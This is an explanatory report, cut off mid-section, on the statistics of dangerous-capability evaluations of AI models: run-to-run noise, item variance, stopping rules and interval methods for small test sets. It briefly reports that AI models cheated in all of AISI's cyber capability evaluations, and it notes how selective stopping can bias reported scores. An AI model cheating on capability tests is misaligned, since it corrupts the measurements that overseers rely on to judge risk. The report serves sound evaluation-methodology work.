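# Run-to-run noise and small test sets in dangerous-capability evaluations

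## What a dangerous-capability score measures and why it varies

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model could help someone cause serious harm, most often by making a biological or chemical weapon or breaking into computer systems. AI developers run these tests on new models, usually before release, and use the results to judge how risky a model is and which safeguards it needs. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed reporting standard, traces the practice to companies' own safety policies, voluntary commitments to the White House and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

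Governments test models too. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), founded in 2023, reports that it studied more than 30 leading systems within about two years. Its US counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the standards agency NIST. The two sometimes test a model together, and AISI describes one such test of the cyber skills of a model called Kimi K3. Outside organisations also build tests, including Irregular, a cyber company, and SecureBio, a biology non-profit.

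A dangerous-capability evaluation often produces a single score, which is then compared with a threshold. In September 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Mythos 5.1 listed scores of 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks. Anthropic considers a score above 0.80 on either task notable. The 0.81 is only just above that threshold. Another run might have scored 0.79 or 0.85, and the score alone is not enough to tell how likely that is.

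### Five kinds of test

The tests come in five main formats, and they differ enormously in size.

- Question sets. The model answers written questions and software marks the answers. AISI describes prompting a model with hundreds of questions as a common quick check.
- Long agentic tasks. The model works alone through many steps, with tools such as a command line or web search. These sets are much smaller: one suite in Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* has 22 challenges, and Anthropic's long virology test has two.
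- Simulated networks to attack, or cyber ranges. Experts build a fake company network and the model tries to take it over. "The Last Ones", a range with 32 steps, is a single network, and several models got 10 attempts each at the full budget in AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.
- Uplift trials. People attempt a task with the model's help, and others attempt it with ordinary tools such as internet search. Participants are scarce. A related Anthropic exercise, in which every team had the model, involved five biologists with PhDs.
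- Expert panels. Specialists work with the model and rate how much it helped. Anthropic reports ratings from three chemistry experts on a scale from 0 to 4. Two put the model on a par with a knowledgeable specialist, and the third gave it a 0.

In this report, an *item* is one question, task or challenge. A *run* is one attempt at an item, or one pass through the whole set, so five runs of 20 items make 100 attempts. A *score* is usually the share of attempts that succeed, though some tests give partial credit, for example by averaging the number of steps completed on a cyber range.

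The *harness* is the prompts, tools, budgets and code that surround the model during the test. It matters enough that Stanford AIMS Lab, a research group on AI measurement, treats the model and its supporting software together as the test subject in agentic benchmarks. A *snapshot* is a version of a model saved at some point in its training. Two snapshots with the same product name can score differently. One snapshot of Claude Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 runs and a newer one in 6 of 10, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*.

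### Twelve out of twenty

Suppose a model attempts 20 items once each and solves 12, for a score of 60%. Suppose also that the items were drawn at random from a huge pool of similar ones, and that the model would solve exactly 60% of the pool. On another random draw of 20 items, the same model would solve exactly 12 only about 18% of the time. About a quarter of the time, it would solve fewer than 10 or more than 14.

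The *standard error* is the typical distance between the score and the figure for the whole pool. For a share p of n items, it is √(p(1 − p)/n), which here is √(0.6 × 0.4/20), or about 11 percentage points. Because n is under a square root, halving the error requires four times as many items, so 80 items would reduce it to about 5.5 points.

A *95% confidence interval* extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the score, here from about 39% to 81%. If an evaluator repeated the test many times with fresh items and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true figure. With only 20 items, this formula is a rough approximation, but it gives roughly the right width. The result is therefore compatible with a model that fails most tasks of this kind and with one that solves four in five.

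### This test, or tasks like these?

That calculation assumed that the 20 items stood in for a larger pool, but they don't always need to. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) separates two quantities an evaluator might want to know. *Benchmark accuracy* is the model's expected score on exactly the items in the test set, and *generalised accuracy* is its expected score on the wider population of similar items. The average score can estimate both, but the uncertainty is very different for each.

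Scores vary in two ways. *Within-item variance* is variation between repeated runs on the same item, and *between-item variance* is variation in the success rate from one item to another. Two tests with the same average can have quite different amounts of each. In an example from NIST's *New Report*, a group of models averaged roughly 83% both on word problems about simple tables and on a test of logical fallacies. Repeated runs on the same question gave more consistent results on the table test, but success rates varied more from question to question.

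To see how this affects an interval, suppose the model attempts each of the 20 items five times. It solves 10 items on every run, two items on three runs each, two items on two runs each, and six items on none. That makes 60 successes in 100 attempts, so the score is still 60%.

| What the interval is for | Standard error | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark accuracy (these 20 items) | 2.4 points | 55% to 65% |
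| Generalised accuracy (items like these) | 10.1 points | 40% to 80% |
| Neither: all 100 attempts treated as independent | 4.9 points | 50% to 70% |

With N items, R runs per item, within-item variance W and between-item variance B, the squared standard error is W/(N × R) for benchmark accuracy and (B + W/R)/N for generalised accuracy. In this example, W is about 0.06 and B about 0.19. Only four items have results that vary from run to run, so another five runs on the same 20 items would give almost the same score. A new set of 20 could easily contain 8 or 13 items that the model always solves. Extra runs on the old items don't reduce that uncertainty, because R divides only W in the second formula.

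Pooling all the attempts, as in the last row of the table, is a tempting mistake. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (Zhou, Wen and colleagues, 2026) measured the size of the error with data from 16 models, each run five times on 99 programming problems. For the median model, the pooled interval was about half as wide as it should have been for new problems and about twice as wide as it should have been for the fixed set. The same arithmetic applies to weapons tests. Zhou and colleagues also point out that a single run per item cannot separate the two kinds of variance, so an evaluator who has only "12 out of 20" can compute the wide interval for new problems but not the narrow one for the fixed set.

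For someone worried about misuse, the wide interval is usually the relevant one. An attacker will bring a target or problem that is not on the test, and the concern is how often the model would succeed at tasks of that kind. Benchmark accuracy suits narrower questions, such as whether a new snapshot beats the old one on the same set. NIST notes that two models can differ clearly in benchmark accuracy even when the data do not show which has the higher generalised accuracy.

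Zero Energy is AISI's hardest cyber range, a hardened network with no deliberately planted way in. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt. These results are very strong evidence about Zero Energy, but it is only one item, and more runs on it can't show how much success varies between networks. The case for expecting similar results elsewhere rests on the range's realism. It follows many defensive best practices, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed its design. Those are good reasons, but they don't provide a standard error for success on other networks.

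Even with many items, the "wider population" they are meant to represent is partly fictional. Zhou and colleagues used the most recent problems from a website rather than a random sample, so they call the population interpretation an idealisation. The items in a biology test are the ones a few specialists thought of and had time to write. The wide interval is reliable only to the extent that those items resemble a random draw from the tasks that matter.

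### Noise and bias

Runs differ because language models generate text partly at random, and *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars* also lists hardware and the test environment as sources of randomness. Test items differ in difficulty, so a new set could contain more or fewer that the model can solve. Prompts and harnesses matter because a reworded instruction or a bigger budget can turn a failure into a success. Graders, whether people or other models, disagree about borderline answers. Participants in an uplift trial vary in skill, and in a group of five, one unusually able person can change the average a lot.

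Some of the resulting error is *noise*, which pushes the score up on one occasion and down on another, and averages out with more data of the right kind. *Bias* pushes the score in the same direction every time, so collecting more data in the same way doesn't remove it. The extra data only narrows the interval around the wrong score, which makes that score look trustworthy.

For example, a model with safety training may decline a virology task that it could have done, and the refusal then counts as a failure. Anthropic had this problem with Mythos 5.1, so it took several scores from an earlier snapshot without the harmlessness safeguards. This removes most of the refusals, but the earlier snapshot may have been slightly less capable than the final one. Limits on computation can also bias scores downwards. AISI's *Optimal stopping* describes earlier findings that evaluations with fixed limits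 systematically underestimate what newer models can do.

Other biases push scores up. AISI has found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, and undetected cheating counts as success. In the Zero Energy test, a setup error gave the models extra starting access. If that access made the test easier, it could have done so in every run, and more runs with the same error would not have revealed the bias.

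Prompt wording and the choice of grader fall between bias and noise. If an evaluator uses one prompt and one grader throughout, the quirks of both affect every score. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) simulated this situation and found that the usual confidence intervals missed the true value more often as the number of items grew, because the intervals shrank while the error from the prompt and grader stayed the same. An evaluator who tries several prompts and graders turns part of this bias into noise, and can measure the error and average some of it out.

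A test can also measure the wrong thing precisely. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity* gives the example of a coding benchmark with stable scores whose items came from a tutorial site in the top models' training data. Rerunning the benchmark would produce the same misleading ranking.

### Why the tests are small

More items would help a lot, but a good one can take months to make. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy, with help from the security firm SpecterOps. Anthropic's two long virology tasks involved three outside organisations. Few people have the expertise to write such tasks, and fewer still can check whether an unusual answer would work.

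Long runs also take time and money. Some frontier evaluations need hundreds of millions of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), according to AISI. But the price isn't always an obstacle. GPT-6.2 Astra's median solve of Zero Energy cost $168, so a dozen runs would cost roughly $2,000, which is surely far less than the cost of five months of specialists' work. For a test like this, adding a run is far cheaper than adding a network. Unfortunately, adding a network would improve the estimate of generalised accuracy much more.

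Secrecy makes it harder to share the work of writing questions. McCaslin and colleagues warn that publishing some details of these tests could help malicious users, and recommend showing the sensitive parts to an independent third party instead. Public calls for questions have produced large benchmarks in other fields, but a public call for thousands of new weapons-related questions would be a bad idea. Public questions can also leak into training data, and they then measure what a model has memorized.

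Time also limits how many runs evaluators can do. McCaslin and colleagues describe evaluators working under intense time pressure because companies release models on aggressive commercial schedules. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy from 10 to 13 November 2026, before OpenAI launched the model later that month. The median solve took 15.4 hours. At that pace, about six runs fit back to back in four full days, so AISI could only have completed 12 by running some at the same time.

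## Run-to-run noise and what repeated runs can remove

Extra runs are usually cheaper than extra items, but how much they help depends on how much of the uncertainty comes from the runs.

### Why one model gives different results on one item

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called *temperature* controls how random the choice is. At temperature 0, the software always takes the most probable token.

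Runs at temperature 0 can differ, although in theory they should be identical, and part of the reason is rounding. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits. Adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. Adding the two 4s first and then the 1,000 gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. The chips that run language models do huge numbers of additions in parallel, and the order can depend on the hardware and on how the server groups requests. The resulting errors are tiny, but they can change which token the model picks when two are almost equally probable.

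*WatchPoint* (2026), a test of agents that build web software, includes a check on the size of run-to-run noise. One model attempted the same 980 tasks twice at temperature 0, in two set-ups that differed only in what happened after a failed first attempt. The first attempts should therefore have had identical results, but 113 tasks (11.5%) switched between pass and fail. A second model's results switched on 12.7% of 820 tasks.

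Some of those switches may have come from the environment rather than the model. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, list slow connections, limits on how often an agent can call a service, automatic retries and time limits among the sources of noise. In their experiments, an answer that took more than 120 seconds counted as wrong, so a slow server could turn a success into a failure. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) point out in *Identical Runs, Different Results* that the provider of a commercial model service can also change the model's exact build, or route requests differently, without the evaluator knowing.

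Evaluators can remove some of this noise. When several governments' AI institutes tested agents together, they found that some public test sets used a language model to imitate the agent's tools, so the same command could return different output each time. The institutes wrote the tools by hand instead (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026, *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*).

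One changed token may not matter in a short answer, but in a long agentic task it can change everything that follows, because the model conditions each new token on all the earlier ones. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) describes two runs of Qwen3-32B at temperature 0 that had to add a method to a piece of Django, a web framework. The runs matched for 93 tokens, then one continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first run searched a single file and put the new method in a place that broke the code. The second searched a whole directory, examined the code more carefully and solved the task.

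Runs usually diverge early. For one of the agents in the same study, the median first difference came at token 5 at the model's normal temperature and at token 56 at temperature 0, so temperature 0 only delayed it. Most of these differences probably don't change the outcome, since almost nine in ten *WatchPoint* tasks ended the same way both times. But a long task has many points at which one could. A model with a 98% chance of getting through each step of a 32-step attack, the length of The Last Ones, would finish only 52% of the time if it couldn't retry.

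Bjarnason and colleagues expect longer tasks to be noisier for this kind of reason, but did not test this. Real agents can also notice a mistake and recover, which would reduce the noise. Still, scores on long tasks can vary widely between runs. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of office work with business software, one model scored 0.80 on an expense-reimbursement task in one run and 0.10 in another.

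### Sixty thousand attempts at fixing bugs

To measure this noise, Bjarnason and colleagues tested six configurations, pairing each of three models with two harnesses. They ran each configuration ten times at its recommended temperature and ten times at temperature 0. Every run covered all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, for a total of 60,000 attempts. In each task, the agent must fix a real software bug, and automated tests check the result.

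The best of the ten runs beat the worst by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the configuration and temperature. For example, Qwen3-32B with one harness averaged 23.9%, but single runs scored from 21.4% to 26.4%. The standard deviation across runs ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5.

Temperature 0 did not reduce the spread for any of the six configurations, and for four of them the spread was larger. Some of the increases may be chance, because a standard deviation from ten runs is itself uncertain by about a quarter. Temperature 0 also lowered the average score of the model DeepSWE-preview from 31.4% at its normal temperature to 20.4% with the same harness. An evaluator who chose temperature 0 to reduce noise would have underestimated that model by 11 percentage points, which is a worse problem than noise in a test for dangerous capabilities.

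The study also gives the number of runs needed to detect an improvement with 80% probability at the usual 5% significance level. With the median amount of noise, a 2-point gain takes about nine runs of each agent. Halving the gain quadruples the number of runs needed, so a 1-point gain takes about 36.

These figures are for coding tasks and a test with 500 items. Tests of hazardous capabilities often have far fewer items, so their scores should be noisier. If individual items were equally unpredictable, a set of 20 would have a standard deviation between runs of 1.5 × √(500/20), or 7.5 points. Detecting a gain of 10 points would then take nine runs, and detecting a gain of 2 points would take about 220. Detecting 2 points takes about the same total number of attempts with either set (4,500 for nine runs of 500 items and about 4,400 for 220 runs of 20), because run-to-run noise depends on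 that total.

The extreme case is a test with one item, such as a single cyber range. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka gave coding agents one task, improving a program that predicts flight delays. They ran each of six combinations of agent and model 52 times. The typical standard deviation between identical runs was larger than the gap between the best and worst combinations' averages. When they compared two combinations using three runs of each, the weaker one came out ahead 28% to 44% of the time.

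### Splitting the variance

All of those repeats used the same fixed set of items. With new items, variance between items also matters. The two standard-error formulas given earlier come from a short derivation.

Suppose a model solves an item with probability p. A single run scores 1 or 0, and the variance of that score is p(1 − p). This is 0.25 when p is 0.5, about 0.05 when p is 0.95, and zero when the model always succeeds or always fails. The within-item variance W is the average of p(1 − p) over all items. Averaging R independent runs of each item reduces this variance to W/R.

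The between-item variance B is the variance of p from item to item. If an evaluator draws an item at random and runs it R times, the average can miss the population figure for two reasons. The item may be unusually easy or hard, which contributes B, and the runs may be lucky or unlucky, which contributes W/R. Luck averages out to zero on easy and hard items alike, so the two errors are uncorrelated and their variances add. Averaging over n independently drawn items divides the total by n:

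variance of the score = B/n + W/(nR)

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) calls the first term data noise and the second prediction noise. Generalised accuracy has both terms, and benchmark accuracy has only prediction noise.

Now take a test with 20 items, a between-item variance of 0.15 and a within-item variance of 0.06. These are the standard errors, in percentage points:

| Runs per item | Total attempts | Generalised accuracy | Benchmark accuracy |
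|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 10.2 | 5.5 |
| 2 | 40 | 9.5 | 3.9 |
| 5 | 100 | 9.0 | 2.4 |
| 10 | 200 | 8.8 | 1.7 |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 8.7 | 0 |

Running each of the 20 items five times cuts the error in benchmark accuracy by more than half, but it reduces the error in generalised accuracy only from 10.2 points to 9.0. More runs of the same items cannot bring that error below 8.7 points, which is √(0.15/20). Running 40 different items once each would reduce it to 7.2 points.

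Mustahsan and colleagues do a similar calculation for a fixed budget of 400 attempts, with between-item variance five times the within-item variance. Spreading the attempts over 100 items instead of 10 lowers the standard error by 68%. If the items already exist, an evaluator should use all of them before repeating any.

A within-item variance (W) of 0.06 is reasonable, but some agentic tests probably have twice as much run-to-run noise. Two runs of an item disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), so W is half the share of items that switch between pass and fail. In *WatchPoint*, 11.5% of tasks switched, which gives a W of about 0.058. For SWE-bench Verified, a standard deviation of 1.5 points over 500 items gives a W of about 0.11.

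The formula also assumes the runs are independent. If an evaluator does all five runs on one afternoon while the server is overloaded, they may all hit the same time limits. The runs will then agree more than independent runs would, and the calculated error will be too small. Spreading the runs over several days would help.

### A ceiling on what repeats can buy

For generalised accuracy, repeated runs can at most remove the W term from the variance. Going from one run per item to infinitely many divides the variance by (B + W)/B, or 1 + W/B. Zhou and colleagues call this factor the variance ceiling, and it is 1.4 in the example above.

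In their data from programming problems, the ceiling ranged from 1.05 to 1.71, with a median of 1.34. The width of an interval depends on the square root of the variance, so unlimited repeats would narrow the median model's interval by 14% and the most variable model's by 23%. The gains are small because the models passed all five times or failed all five times on about 80% of problems, and running such a problem again is very unlikely to produce a different result.

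That result comes from one benchmark, at a temperature of 0.3, with models that wrote a single answer and used no tools. A higher temperature, or a test with more items of medium difficulty for the model, would probably raise the ceiling.

The *intraclass correlation*, or ICC, is B/(B + W), the share of the total variance that comes from differences between items, so the ceiling is 1 divided by the ICC. An ICC near 1 means that each item gets the same result in nearly every run, while an ICC near 0 means that chance variation between runs affects results much more than differences between items do.

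Mustahsan and colleagues measured the ICC with 64 runs per question on two benchmarks: GAIA, whose questions need tools and several steps of reasoning, and FRAMES, whose questions need facts from several documents. The values varied a lot. The paper follows a convention from medical research, treating an ICC of at least 0.75 as good reliability and anything under 0.50 as poor.

*What a CAGE 4 Score Measures* (2026), an audit of a cyber-defence benchmark, reports a far lower value. For one trained defender across 100 simulated episodes, the defender's own random choices produced 88.9% of the variance in its scores, and differences between episodes produced the rest. Two runs with the same random seeds (the numbers that start the random number generator) gave exactly the same score, so an evaluator who fixed the seeds would get a repeatable result that still depended mostly on the defender's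 random choices.

| Test | ICC | Most that repeats can narrow the interval for new items | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming problems, median model | 0.74 | 14% | Zhou and colleagues |
| GAIA, hardest level, GPT-5 with search | 0.63 | 21% | Mustahsan and colleagues |
| FRAMES, GPT-5 with search | 0.50 | 30% | Mustahsan and colleagues |
| GAIA, hardest level, GPT-4o with search | 0.30 | 45% | Mustahsan and colleagues |
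| CAGE 4, one defender | 0.11 | 67% | *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures* |

The third column is 1 − √ICC. It shows that repeated runs help substantially on some tests and barely at all on others, so an evaluator needs to measure the ICC on the test in question. A pilot is enough for this, since Zhou and colleagues found that two or three runs per item gave a usable estimate of the ceiling.

The ICC is easy to misread when a model fails nearly every question, which is common in dangerous-capability tests. On the hardest GAIA questions, GPT-4o solved 6.6% with an ICC of 0.30, and GPT-5 solved 44.2% with an ICC of 0.63. Mustahsan and colleagues take the higher ICC as a sign that GPT-5 was more consistent. But their figures imply that GPT-5 also had higher within-item variance, about 0.09 compared with 0.04, so its results on a given question were less predictable. GPT-4o had little variance within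 or between items because it nearly always failed. Reporting W and B separately avoids this confusion.

Small pilots can also make the ICC look too high. GPT-4o's ICC on those questions was 0.43 with two runs per question and 0.30 with 64. Part of the drop probably comes from the formula, which takes the variance of the items' averages as B without subtracting the leftover run noise, W/R. Zhou and colleagues subtract this noise.

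Repeats are more useful for comparing two models on the same items. An item that is hard for one model is usually hard for the other, so much of the between-item variance cancels out when the evaluator subtracts one score from the other. Wang measured both kinds of noise for many pairs of models and found that run-to-run noise usually made up most of the remaining variance.

Cost can also justify more repeats than the ceiling alone would. If each new item costs c and each run costs g, the best number of runs per item is √((W × c)/(B × g)), according to Zhou and colleagues. On their problems, five runs were best if writing a new problem cost roughly 70 to 90 times as much as a run. For cyber ranges, the ratio is much higher. Suppose a new range costs $100,000 to build, a run costs $168 (the median for GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy), and W/B is 0.4, as in the 20-item example. The best number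 of runs on each range would then be about 15. The $100,000 is invented and the real variance ratio could be very different, but the calculation is a decent argument for running an expensive range more than once or twice, even for someone who cares only about new networks.

### Deciding when to stop

Evaluators don't have to fix the number of runs in advance. They can check the results as they come in and stop when they have enough. This could save a lot of money on long tasks, but evaluators risk stopping because the result looks right.

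Suppose a model completes a cyber range half the time. An evaluator runs it once. If it succeeds, they stop and report 100%. If it fails, they suspect bad luck, run it once more and report the average of the two runs. Half the time they report 100%, a quarter of the time 50%, and a quarter of the time 0%. Their reported score averages 62.5%, although the true rate is 50% and they counted every run. A developer who hoped for a low score, and so stopped after a first failure but ran the model again after a first success, would report 37.5% on average.

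Throwing away runs is even worse. If a model's score is equally likely to fall above or below a threshold, a developer who runs the test up to five times, stops at the first score below the threshold and reports only that one will get a reassuring score 97% of the time.

Repeated significance tests have a similar problem. An evaluator might check after each batch of runs whether the score differs from a threshold, accepting a 5% chance of a false alarm at each check. After five equal batches, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 14%. Some statistical methods account for repeated checks. *CELEUS* (2026), a system for evaluating language models, uses one called an "anytime-valid" test, which keeps the chance of ever raising a false alarm below a chosen level no matter how often the evaluator checks. This guarantee requires that the decision to stop depend only on data already collected.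 The test limits false alarms but does not remove bias from the average score. The average was biased for the evaluator who stopped after one success, even though that decision also depended only on data already collected.

AISI's tool for this problem, *optstop*, stops testing when the estimate is precise, whether it is high or low. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes how the tool keeps updating a hierarchical statistical model of the results and uses it to calculate a *credible interval*, a range that contains the true value with a stated probability (97% by default) if the model's assumptions hold. The tool stops repeating an item when the interval for that item is narrow enough, and ends the test when the interval for the whole set is. A fallback rule ends the test when the interval has almost stopped shrinking. The interval may still be wide at that point, so evaluators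 need to report its final width.

Pilditch tried the tool in nine settings, each with 200 items and 10 runs per item. All the planned runs went ahead while the tool recorded where it would have stopped, so he could compare the shortened test with the full one. The tool would have skipped between 57% and 97% of the runs. On a scale from 0 to 1, the shortened and full scores differed by 0.006 on average and by 0.022 at most. The reduction in runs was largest for continuous scores, because each one carries more information than a pass or fail.

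Most dangerous-capability tests are much smaller than that, and AISI notes that leaner designs may save less. In the 20-item example, five runs per item would give a 97% interval about 11 points wide for benchmark accuracy. Reaching Pilditch's target of 5 points would take about 23 runs per item. With a budget of five, the precision rule would never stop the whole test early, although the tool might still skip a few repeats on very predictable items.

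The narrow interval is also for the wrong quantity if the concern is misuse in general, because optstop tracks the average success rate on the items in the test, which is close to benchmark accuracy. This probably explains an odd result in Pilditch's simulations, where intervals meant to contain the true population average 94% of the time did so only about 80% of the time. In those simulations W/R equalled B, which makes an interval for the fixed items about 71% as wide as one for new items. An interval that narrow should contain the population average about 82% of the time, close to what he found. An evaluator who wants generalised accuracy can still use optstop to avoid wasted runs, but should calculate the final interval separately.

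Rare successes are the hardest case. If a model succeeds once in 150 attempts, a short test may contain no successes or an unrepresentative number, and a tool that stops based only on precision can stop too soon. In one simulation with a true success rate of 0.65%, Pilditch found that optstop without its safeguard stopped after 120 attempts and estimated 2.7%, about four times the true rate. When the estimated success rate is very low, the safeguard multiplies the width of the interval by five before comparing it with the target. With the safeguard, optstop continued to 910 attempts and estimated 0.8%.

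For that simulation, though, Pilditch set the safeguard to apply to any estimate below 10%. The default limit is 1%, so an early estimate of 2.7% might not trigger it. Evaluators should probably raise the limit before starting a test in which even rare success would matter.

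## Small test sets and the intervals they allow

Nearly all the intervals so far extend 1.96 standard errors to either side of the score. This method usually works well with hundreds of items, but with 20 it can give an interval that is far too narrow or that includes scores below 0% or above 100%. These problems are worst for scores near 0% or 100%, which dangerous-capability tests often produce.

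### How the usual formula fails

Much of current practice follows *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), which recommends printing a standard error beneath every score and using it to compute the 95% interval. The central limit theorem justifies this method when there are many independent results, because their average then follows a bell curve, even if each result is just a pass or a fail. With only 20 results, the average may not follow a bell curve even roughly, especially if almost all of the results are passes.

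If a model solves 18 of 20 items, the standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1/20), or 6.7 percentage points, so the 95% interval runs from 76.9% to 103.1%, which is above the highest possible score. The upper limit also exceeds 100% when the model solves 17 or 19 items, and the lower limit falls below zero when it solves one, two or three.

The problem is worse with a perfect score, because the formula calculates the standard error from the score itself. A score of 20 out of 20 gives a standard error of √(1 × 0/20), which is zero, and an interval from 100% to 100%. Taken literally, this means that 20 items are enough to prove that the model can solve every similar item. A score of 0 out of 20 also gives a standard error of zero, which would imply that the model can't solve any similar item.

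Even if it were cut off at 100%, the interval would still miss the true success rate too often. A model with a true rate of 90% will solve all 20 items about 12% of the time, which produces a zero-width interval at 100% that excludes the true rate. Occasionally the model will score so low that the whole interval falls below 90%. The "95%" interval therefore contains the true rate only about 88% of the time.

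Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, measured how common this is by simulating tests with known success rates. They drew 100 true rates at random between 0 and 1 and simulated 200 tests per rate at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 items), for a total of 80,000. The 95% intervals contained the true rate 92.5% of the time at 100 items, and less often for smaller tests.

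The simulation is simple enough that its average coverage can be calculated exactly. Coverage is about 50% with three items, 77% with 10 and 87% with 30. With three items, half of the simulated models score either zero or three, which produces a zero-width interval that always misses the true value.

The same failures appear with real models. On a 20-question test of tool use, Bowyer and colleagues found that the usual formula gave some models zero-width intervals and others intervals that went past 100%. They don't name a number of items above which the formula is safe, because the answer depends on the setting. The formula is tolerable for a test with 100 items and a middling score, since coverage of 92.5% instead of 95% would rarely change a decision. For a test with 20 items and a score of 90%, other methods are better and just as easy to compute.

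### Better intervals for 18 out of 20

The *Wilson interval* fixes the usual formula's main mistake, which is to calculate the standard error from the observed score. An evaluator instead goes through every possible true rate, calculates the standard error that a model with that rate would have, and keeps the rate if the observed score is within 1.96 of those standard errors. For example, a true rate of 70% has a standard error of 10.2 points. The observed 90% is 1.95 standard errors above it, so 70% is just inside the interval. Solving for the two end points gives

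(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where p is the observed share, n the number of items and z is 1.96. The limits never leave the range from 0 to 1, and the width is never zero. A perfect 20 out of 20 gives an interval from 84% to 100%.

The *Clopper–Pearson interval* uses exact binomial probabilities instead of a bell curve. Its lower limit is the true rate at which a model would solve 18 or more items only 2.5% of the time, and its upper limit is the rate at which a model would solve 18 or fewer only 2.5% of the time. For k successes in n items, these limits are the 2.5% point of Beta(k, n − k + 1) and the 97.5% point of Beta(k + 1, n − k). Coverage is at least 95% whatever the true rate, but this guarantee makes the interval wider.

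The *Beta posterior* gives a credible interval. An evaluator starts with a prior, a probability distribution that describes their beliefs about the success rate before the test. If the prior is Beta(a, b), then after k successes in n items the updated distribution is Beta(a + k, b + n − k), and the interval runs from its 2.5% point to its 97.5% point. The uniform prior (a = b = 1) makes every success rate equally likely and has the same effect as adding one success and one failure to the data. The *Jeffreys prior* (a = b = ½) makes rates near 0 and 1 somewhat more likely and has the effect of adding half a success and half a failure.

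| Method | 95% interval for 18 of 20 | 95% interval for 2 of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Usual formula | 76.9% to 103.1% | −3.1% to 23.1% |
| Wilson | 69.9% to 97.2% | 2.8% to 30.1% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 68.3% to 98.8% | 1.2% to 31.7% |
| Beta posterior, uniform prior | 69.6% to 97.0% | 3.0% to 30.4% |
| Beta posterior, Jeffreys prior | 71.6% to 97.9% | 2.1% to 28.4% |

For 2 of 20, the usual interval is about as wide as most of the others but too low, with an upper limit 5 to 9 percentage points below theirs. An evaluator who wants to know how capable the model might be would be falsely reassured. The choice of formula hardly matters for a score in the middle. For 12 of 20, the usual formula gives 39% to 81% and Wilson gives 39% to 78%.

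Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, compared these methods in September while building evalstats, a free statistics package for AI evaluations. The simulations used 12 true success rates from 2% to 98% and test sizes up to 100 items, with 2,000 simulated tests for each combination. Arawjo measured both coverage and an *interval score*, which is the interval's width plus a penalty for each miss, so lower is better.

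| Method | Average coverage | Worst coverage | Coverage with 15 items | Interval score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual formula | 82.6% | 16.6% | 69.1% | 0.441 |
| Bootstrap | 82.5% | 16.6% | 69.4% | 0.436 |
| Wilson | 95.3% | 90.8% | 95.6% | 0.244 |
| Clopper–Pearson | 97.6% | 95.0% | 98.6% | 0.248 |
| Beta posterior, uniform prior | 94.9% | 81.0% | 96.7% | 0.245 |
| Beta posterior, Jeffreys prior | 95.6% | 89.0% | 96.3% | 0.239 |

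Jeffreys had the best interval score and Wilson came second. Arawjo made Wilson the package's default to avoid mixing schools of statistics, since Jeffreys is Bayesian. Clopper–Pearson was the only method whose coverage never fell below 95%, so it suits an evaluator who wants that guarantee.

The *bootstrap* did as badly as the usual formula. It draws new samples from the observed results, with repeats allowed, and measures how much the average varies. If all 20 results are successes, every new sample is also all successes, so the interval again has zero width. Arawjo strongly advises against using it with fewer than 100 items.

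Seven of the 12 success rates in these simulations were 10% or lower, or 90% or higher, where the usual formula is least accurate. The formula did better on samples from real benchmark results, but its coverage with 15 items was still only 84.9%, compared with 96.1% for Wilson intervals. Extreme rates are also realistic for dangerous-capability tests, so the simulations don't seem unfair to the usual formula.

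The Wilson and Clopper–Pearson formulas work only for passes and fails. Partial-credit scores, such as the share of steps completed on a cyber range, need another method. Arawjo recommends a t-interval, which replaces the 1.96 in the usual formula with a larger multiplier when the sample is small. The interval is calculated on a transformed scale that stretches out values near 0 and 1, and its limits are then converted back to values between 0 and 1. For continuous scores, this interval's coverage averaged 95.1% and never fell below 90.4%, while an ordinary t-interval's coverage fell as low as 37.6%.

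The evalstats package prints no statistics for fewer than 15 items. Under that rule, a test with two long tasks, like Anthropic's virology test, would have no interval for performance on other tasks of the same kind. That seems right to me as a default, but the Clopper–Pearson interval is valid for any number of independent items. With two successes out of two, it runs from 16% to 100%, which at least shows how little two tasks can establish.

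### Questions that share a source

All of these methods assume that the items are independent, but often they aren't. A biology test might have four questions about each of five laboratory protocols, and a model that understands a protocol will tend to get all four right. Repeated runs of one item are an extreme case, since they differ only by chance. Statisticians call a group of related results like these a *cluster*.

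Suppose a model answers 12 of those 20 questions correctly. If every protocol were equally hard for it, it would get an average of 2.4 out of 4 on each. Here are its actual results:

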